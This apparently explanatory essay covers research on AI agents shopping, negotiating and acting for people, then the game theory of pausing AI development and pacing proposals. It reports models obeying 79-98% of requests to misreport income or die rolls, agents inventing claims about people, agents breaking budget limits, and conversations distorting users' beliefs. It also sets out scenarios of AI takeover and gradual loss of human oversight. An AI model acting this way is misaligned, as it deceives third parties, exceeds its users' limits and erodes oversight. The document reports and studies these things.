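Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The change had no clear effect in three-quarters of the tests, but in the rest it sometimes raised the product's share of sales by more than 20 percentage points. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured such influence in money. They had models, most of them older, choose between two matched products. They added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to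 one product and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of cue looked equally powerful when prices were equal, each winning at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest cue, a buyer could pay up to $21 more for a $100 pair of headphones. Not all of that premium is necessarily a mistake, since a popular product may be better.

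*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. Each customer wanted particular dishes or building services, plus features such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. Some models came close to the best possible result when the search tool gave them three ideal matches. With a more realistic tool, showing the models 100 results instead of three reduced customers' total benefit by 4% for GPT-4o and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

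The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never chose the third. If real agents behaved this way, a restaurant would gain more by replying faster than by charging less. A delay should therefore be built into the software. Requiring an agent to collect three offers before accepting one would usually add only seconds, and its owner wouldn't have to do anything. All the models in this test have since been replaced, and newer ones may be more likely to wait for other offers.

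### Stronger and weaker agents

A user's agent may have to negotiate against a stronger one. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer negotiations and found that users of weaker agents lost money to users of stronger ones. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that agents in that simulation also broke their users' budget limits and failed to reach deals that would have suited both sides. In the simulated supply chain of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the more capable models acted irrationally at most 0.6% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the weakest.

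Anthropic tested how AI agents of unequal ability trade real goods for people. It ran four copies of a marketplace for its employees at once, though only one led to actual exchanges. In two, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on an average price of about $20. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

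The people with Haiku didn't seem to notice that they might have had better deals, since they saw only the deals they got. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If all 28 had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

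Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices. This is slightly reassuring about the stubborn machine negotiators that worry Acemoglu, though the result comes from colleagues trading items such as ping-pong balls and may not apply to corporations. Anthropic charges more for stronger models, so it had an interest in finding that they get better deals, but the random assignment makes the price gap between stronger and weaker models fairly convincing.

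### When everyone sends an agent

An agent can serve its owner well and still leave a group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one agent acting for everybody with teams in which each person has their own agent. The study tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in four simulated settings.

In one setting, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people ordered food or booked a trip together. One person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, or eating early because of medication. The single agent fulfilled the request about twice as often as the teams did.

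Bad timing seems to explain much of the gap. In at least 94% of team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that made the order or booking. But that agent often checked out before reading its messages, so it had seen the request only 47% to 67% of the time. It honoured the request in 56% to 68% of cases when it had seen it, compared with 19% to 36% when it hadn't.

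Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read everything. The block was brief, involved no person, and gave the agent information it had lacked. With it, 73% of Opus 5's failed orders and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's succeeded, compared with 46% and 30% when the orders were rerun unchanged. Putting one agent in charge of checkout was no better than rerunning the orders unchanged.

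In another setting, patients' agents competed for appointments at a full clinic. When the medical facts arrived over several calls, teams using Opus 5 succeeded for 70% of urgent patients and the single agent for 85%. Better instructions raised the teams' success across all cases to 95%, above the single agent's 84%, so separate agents don't have to do worse. It may also be hard to find one agent that everyone trusts, especially when its users want different things. A landlord and a tenant, for example, probably wouldn't share an agent to negotiate the rent, though sixteen friends might share one to order dinner.

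### Cheating through vague goals

Delegation can also change how the owner behaves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a standard measure of cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported the numbers, and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if reported as ten sixes.

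In the first study, 597 people either reported the numbers themselves or gave the job to a simple program in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of sample reports | About 50% |
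| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. The 15% figure is a little harsh because anyone who moved the dial even one notch from accuracy counted as cheating, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers.

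In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. Three of the four models tested carried out 98% of requests to cheat fully, and the fourth carried out 79%. About half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by obeying.

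Köbis and colleagues repeated this with a more realistic task, in which people reported earnings subject to a 35% tax for the Red Cross. The models were more reluctant, but each still obeyed most requests to hide all the income. On average, people asked a machine to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they asked a human agent to declare.

Warning the models helped. An explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, added at the end of the user's message, worked better than a general reminder about honesty, but a company can't write such a ban for every possible lie. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current models may obey at different rates. The results of the first two studies don't depend on the models, because those studies used simple programs and the cheating began with people.

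### Hesitation as a moral brake

Köbis and colleagues think that vague goals make cheating easier because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. People who report their own die rolls have to type a false number each time they cheat, and can stop before each one. Those who write rules for a software agent have to spell out the lie only once, and those who instruct it by turning a dial towards profit never have to spell it out.

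This suggests that hesitation helps prevent wrongdoing when it makes people face what they are about to do. The experiments didn't vary how long people had to decide, so they offer no evidence that extra time alone makes anyone more honest. If people had to wait ten seconds after turning the dial, they might spend that time thinking only about the money.

A better safeguard would ask the owner to approve a specific act rather than a vague goal. Suppose a tenant tells an agent to get a deposit back. Before writing to the landlord, the agent could ask, "Shall I say the stain was there when you moved in?" The tenant would then have to approve or reject that particular lie. None of these experiments tested such a question. It might also be needed when the owner does not want to cheat. In the group orders and bookings that Paliskara and colleagues studied, agents invented claims about people in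 more than half of the team runs that used Claude models, though nobody had told them to lie.

Replacing a human agent with software also removes someone who might refuse. A client who wants to hide income must find an accountant willing to help, and some will refuse. If software does whatever the client asks, the only remaining moral check is the client's own conscience.

Delegation sometimes makes people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Deciding on a fair contribution in advance might protect people from the temptation to hold back during the game. People misuse human agents too. In an experiment the paper cites, people who could choose someone to share out money for them tended to pick whoever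 would give the least away.

### Do people notice or mind?

The losses in these experiments were small and quick. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for more serious ones in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It called a conversation "disempowering" if it led someone to false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. This is close to the first sense of autonomy. Merely deferring to an AI doesn't count, and neither does losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, if the person can still live by their values.

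A Claude model rated how much potential each conversation had to do this. The most common kind of severe case, in which the AI might distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Some users asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent them almost unchanged. About one conversation in 5,500 showed signs that someone had acted against their own values on the AI's advice. People who had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives said things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers could detect regret only if the person returned to the same conversation to express it, so the true rate is probably higher.

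People often liked these conversations at the time. In a separate set of chats that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when people seemed to have acted against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People seem to mind once they recognise the problem, and someone who has adopted a false belief usually hasn't recognised it. The share of rated chats with this potential also grew between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI, its users or the people leaving ratings had changed.

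A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore reward the behaviour that users later regret. Sharma and colleagues also allow that many people may genuinely want to defer, which would be less worrying. Researchers would have to ask the same people again months later to tell these two explanations apart.

In most of these conversations, the user still had to press "send". An agent with access to the user's messages could send an angry letter before the user had a last chance to reread and delete it.

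### Confirmation, cooling off, loyalty and liability

The simplest protection is to make the agent ask for approval before it pays. This would catch errors such as a flight booked for the wrong month, but frequent requests lead to approval fatigue and use up the attention the buyer wanted to save. The request would be more useful if it showed the best rejected alternative and any change from the last price paid. Bansal and colleagues favour keeping people in control of high-stakes purchases and giving agents more freedom as they prove trustworthy.

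A cooling-off period lets people change their minds after buying. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason, but this right doesn't cover made-to-order goods, hotel rooms booked for a particular date, or home rentals. It also doesn't help a buyer who never looks at what the agent bought. Agents could make returns much more expensive for shops, since an agent can easily order ten coats so that its owner can try them on and send back nine. Shops would pass some of that cost on to all their customers.

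A duty of loyalty would require an agent to put its user's interests first, as a trustee must. The need for this duty is clearest when a seller pays the company that runs the agent. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi et al., 2026) reports two experiments on sponsored book recommendations, with 2,012 people. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a chat assistant that actively promoted the sponsored books got far more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did. When offered a dollar in place of their book, people in the chat group were not clearly less willing to keep it, so the experiments don't show that the persuasion left them worse off.

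Regulators could test loyalty by measuring how much extra an agent will pay because of a badge or a sponsored sentence, as Buecheler and colleagues did. But companies that lost their commissions might charge users more, and people who could afford only a weak agent would get worse deals. Loyalty also needs limits, because the models that lied about die rolls followed the wishes of the people who wanted them to lie. A lawyer must serve the client but may not lie to the court, and an agent would need a similar rule.

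Someone must also pay when an agent makes a mistake. Anthropic says that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf don't exist yet, but some relevant law does. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows two programs to form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. These rules make it fairly clear that a deal between programs can be valid and that a company is responsible for its own chatbot. It is much less clear whether a buyer can recover a loss from the developer of the buyer's agent.

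Signed instructions, like those in Google's payments protocol, would settle the easy cases. If a shopper authorised £200 and the agent spent £900, the shopper shouldn't have to pay the difference. If the agent stayed within £200 but bought a coat the shopper dislikes, the shopper should probably bear the loss or return the coat. Cases between these are harder. For example, an agent might obey every written limit but rent a flat above a nightclub because the user didn't think to mention noise. Making developers pay for all such mistakes would encourage them to build better agents, but also to refuse difficult tasks, and it would give users less reason to write careful instructions.

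Insurance could cover ordinary errors cheaply. If one purchase in 1,000 goes completely wrong and the average purchase costs £50, the expected loss is 5p per purchase. But insurers rely on mistakes being mostly independent, and a faulty update to a popular model could cause the same mistake in millions of purchases on the same day.

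## Whether anyone can slow down alone

A company that stops to review each new AI model, or an army that stops to check each target, may fall behind a rival that doesn't stop. Some people conclude that competition will keep any pause from lasting, however many people want one. Hill and Gerras's argument from speed relies partly on this idea. The idea is a claim about incentives, so it is easiest to examine as a game.

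### The pause game

Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing AI. Each company can pause for human review before putting each new model to work, or rush ahead without it. The payoffs below are invented, and A's is listed first.

| | B pauses | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Companies A and B would do better if both paused (3 each) than if both rushed (1 each). But if B pauses, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by pausing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and nothing by pausing. Rushing is better for each company whatever the other does, so both rush and get 1. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The trading firms that paid for ever faster cables were in much the same position. Kim describes AI as an arms race in which nobody wants to ease up first (*Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*).

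The result depends on the payoffs in the table, where pausing lowers a company's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does. The review might prevent mistakes worth 1, for example, while the delay weakens the company's competitive position by 2. If the delay did less harm than the mistakes would have, each company would pause even if the other rushed.

This can happen because speed brings little advantage, or because rushing harms whoever does it. Knight Capital would have been better off taking another hour to check its new software, however quickly its competitors installed theirs.

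The case is harder when a rushed model might cause a disaster that hits everyone. Suppose each company would lose 100 in the disaster and gains only 1 by rushing. Rushing is then worthwhile only if the company thinks the chance of disaster is below about 1%. A company that puts the chance at 5% should pause even if its rival rushes, but one that puts it at 0.1% should rush. Even if both sincerely want to avoid the disaster, the less worried company will determine how fast development goes.

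### Repetition and inspection

Companies usually meet more than once. Suppose each pauses until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *w*, a company that keeps pausing gets an average total of 3 / (1 − *w*). One that rushes gets 4 now and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 4 + *w* / (1 − *w*). Pausing is at least as good if *w* is one-third or more, so two selfish companies could keep pausing for a long time.

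If rushing once would bring 20 instead of 4, *w* would have to be above about 89%. A company that expects its next model to win the race permanently expects no later rounds, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter it.

Secrecy also weakens the threat. If a company can rush for *k* rounds before its rival finds out, pausing lasts only if *w*ᵏ is at least one-third. When *w* is 70%, pausing lasts if cheating takes three rounds to discover, but not if it takes four.

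An inspector can help even in a single round. If the inspector has probability *v* of catching a company that rushes, and the fine is *F*, rushing alone is worth 4 − *v* × *F* on average. With a fine of 2, pausing is better if the inspector catches more than half of the companies that rush. A government can impose such a fine on companies in its own country, but nobody can easily impose one on a powerful state.

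### Christiano: keeping time to think

The game takes it for granted that the players know what they want. Christiano (2021), in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, worries that competition will stop people from working that out. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI with human feedback, argues roughly as follows:

1. People need time to learn, talk and settle disagreements before they decide what kind of future they want.
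2. Competition rewards whatever wins. It pushes people to hand work to the first AI available and to adopt ideas because they spread well.
3. Stopping competition would mean halting wars and also any economic growth that might give someone an advantage later, which is a lot to ask.
4. People could instead let AI systems compete for them. The systems would earn money, protect their owners and keep their options open.
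5. The owners could think at their own pace, then tell the systems how to use what they had gained.

The plan requires AI that reliably does what its owners want. It also requires the owners to stay insulated from the competition between their machines, which is difficult because people need to hear one another's arguments to think well, and the same conversations give them chances to manipulate one another. Bargaining is difficult too. Two people who don't yet know which of them will be more powerful have good reason to agree to treat each other fairly, but if they talk slowly while their machines compete quickly, one may be far ahead before they agree.

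The best objection came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who discussed the proposal with Christiano. He said people may reason well only because they lose to competitors when they don't. He argued that the habits of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies feared being conquered or wanted to be as rich. Without that pressure, a society's standards of argument might drift the way clothing fashions do. Dai thought bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed about 20%, and thought competition would prevent only a small part of that loss. Neither had data, and Dai conceded there was no direct evidence of permanent decline.

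Christiano also acknowledged that the ten years or more he had imagined for human deliberation might not be realistic. He has since become more alarmed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano said in November 2026 that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. This pause is narrower than the one he thought too ambitious in 2021, because it would stop only AI development, not other competition.

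### Critch: production that nobody steers

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a future in which people lose control although no single person or machine takes it from them. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells the story in several versions. In the main one:

1. Companies buy software that can do most of a manager's job. Those that don't use it fall behind.
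2. Heavily automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade with one another, until together they can run without anyone else.
3. Waiting for banks run by people wastes time, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they relied on.
4. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so nobody can easily prove harm in court. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people.
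5. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate themselves, and the ending is the same. Critch therefore treats competitive pressure as a control loop, because it expands fast ways of producing things and eliminates slow ones, including people. Shutting down one company would achieve little, since another would take its place. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them. He would try to reduce the pressure through institutions that make it easier to cooperate.

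Critch also describes two versions of a flash war. In one, a country's computers retaliate automatically against an apparent attack. In the other, people watch the computers but have orders to retaliate. A false alarm destroys everyone in both, so putting a person in the loop doesn't help if that person has only one permitted response. The two versions probably differ more than this suggests, since Petrov was supposed to rely on the computer and didn't.

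The main objection to Critch's story is that software wouldn't let a company's shareholders suffocate if it really served them. It could compete as hard as any rival and still use a little of its enormous output to keep people alive. If it didn't, the software's aims would be at fault, not competition.

Critch answers that boards would give up control in small steps. An automated chief executive might at first meet the board often to check that its decisions were what the directors wanted. The meetings would slow the company down, so the directors would tell it to hold fewer, even if it warned that its decisions would then suit them less well. Every board might wish the others would stop doing this. This has the same structure as the pause game, which makes the loss of oversight believable. The further step to extinction is much less convincing, because a board that stopped meeting could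 still leave standing orders, such as a ban on buying up farmland.

### Kulveit and colleagues: institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by looking at what keeps institutions responsive to people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. Anyone who runs these institutions therefore has a reason to keep people fairly healthy, educated and content, even without caring about them.

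AI could make companies and governments less dependent on people. Companies would replace workers with cheaper machines, and people without wages would have less influence as customers. A government that taxed machines and used them for policing would depend less on its citizens' consent. AI would also produce more of what people read and watch. Each change would make the others harder to resist, because rich companies could lobby the government and shape the culture, while citizens without economic power would have little to bargain with. People could lose their influence permanently without any AI attempting a takeover.

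One objection is that people would still have votes and property. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments treat them well because they vote. People could also have their own AI advisers to warn them if they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes and property rights are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them. Countries that live on oil revenue provide some evidence for each side. Many of their governments pay little attention to their citizens, but Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and remains one. This suggests that people should secure their rights while institutions still need people.

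### Land: too late to decide

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks that efforts to slow down are futile. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he describes capitalism as a runaway feedback process, in which technology produces wealth and wealth pays for more technology. As events speed up, there is less time to think, and institutions lose the ability to decide. By the time the public starts to discuss the problem, it is probably too late. Land doesn't regret this, and he sees attempts to regain control as a brake on a process that has no purpose beyond its own growth.

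Land is right that a committee can't keep up with a process that moves thousands of times faster, but people can decide beforehand when to pause it. The Chicago exchange's five-second halt interrupted a crash that no committee could have followed. Scientists have also slowed their own work. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and most resumed after a conference the next year produced safety rules.

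Land could answer that the biologists had little to lose by waiting, and the pause game supports him on that point. His prediction could also be partly self-fulfilling, because a company convinced that its rival will rush no matter what has no reason to pause.

### AI companies try to slow down

AI development now tests whether anyone can slow down alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by mid-2026 the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Many people expected AI to do more and more of the work of building its successors, which would make a lead in AI more valuable and mean that a developer lost more by pausing.

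On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter saying that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also favour preparing such an option, since little would be lost by preparing if the danger turned out to be small.

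In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent them on safety. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

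In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company with a much stronger model could use it to improve later models. He still opposes a complete pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

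Anthropic also took some steps by itself. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

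The pause game predicts this if a short pause does a company little harm and a long one does it a lot. Anthropic accepted the short pause alone and wants a law to impose the long one on everyone. Six weeks is a meaningful delay, because Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are no more than a few months apart. But investors didn't seem to mind. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* notes that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.

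The training delay probably did little to slow the field. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue.

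### Is a pause alone worth it?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He calculates that if the point of no return is six model generations away, the waits will delay it by a total of 84 days. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what others do.

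The writer Scott Alexander argues against "SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. If the most careful companies and employees leave, he argues, less careful ones will build the technology, and the world will be worse off than if the careful ones had stayed.

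Mowshowitz replies that people who are building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue, and that public resignations do raise the alarm. The clearest example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, in posts that drew more than 100 million views. So a unilateral stop might change what voters and politicians demand. The idea that it would change enough minds in time is a guess, and so is Alexander's claim that careful companies make the outcome much safer.

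Amodei also hopes to change companies' incentives through what he calls a "race to the top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If restraint attracts good staff, a company gives up less by pausing. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but suspects that some candidates say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Anthropic is also racing to build more capable models, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

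### Capture and collusion

Critics also doubt the companies' motives. After Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, Scientific American pointed out that the company had confidentially filed to go public days earlier. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition.

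The charge of self-interest fits some parts of the plan better than others. Compulsory tests and audits could burden a small company more than a large one. A waiting period would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models and give the others time to catch up, so it would be an odd way for Anthropic to protect its lead. A self-interested proposal can still be good, but someone other than the companies should write the details.

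Competition law raises a different problem. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Their worry is reasonable, because a group of companies that agree to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel, though expressing support for a slowdown is not obviously an agreement.

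The law therefore discourages the agreement that would let companies escape the pause game. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. A law that imposed the same wait on every company would be simpler, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

### Burnham's proposal, and what anyone could check

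A national law would not bind foreign competitors. On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

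Countries could probably agree on that principle because it leaves so much open. A government could claim that humans were in control whether they were in the loop, on the loop or had only set the limits. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where one state held up the agenda, show how hard it is to settle the details. A useful compact would need promises that a suspicious rival could check, and some are much easier to check than others:

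- **Large training runs.** These need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could look for them at data centres. The AI Futures Project has proposed a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *View* describes its methods of preventing cheating as "pretty far-out".
- **How a company uses a finished model.** An outsider can't see whether a company kept to a 14-day wait. Amodei's solution is to embed independent evaluators in each company with access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors have. Mowshowitz reports that the access so far falls short of this, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.
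- **Whether a model is strong enough for the rule to apply.** On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*. That would give inspectors a number, but a company could lower it by training on the test text, and it could miss abilities that a model gains later in training.
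- **Whether people are really in control.** Inspectors could test reviewers with planted errors, but a government would be unlikely to let a rival do that in its military command centres.

Evaluators in San Francisco and Beijing also can't report on what laboratories in the other city are doing. Amodei acknowledges that an agreement with an authoritarian government would have to deal with secret cheating. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. The restrictions would make an American pause safer for Americans, but they also give China a reason to see the proposal as a way to keep it behind, and so to refuse the inspections that a joint pause would need.
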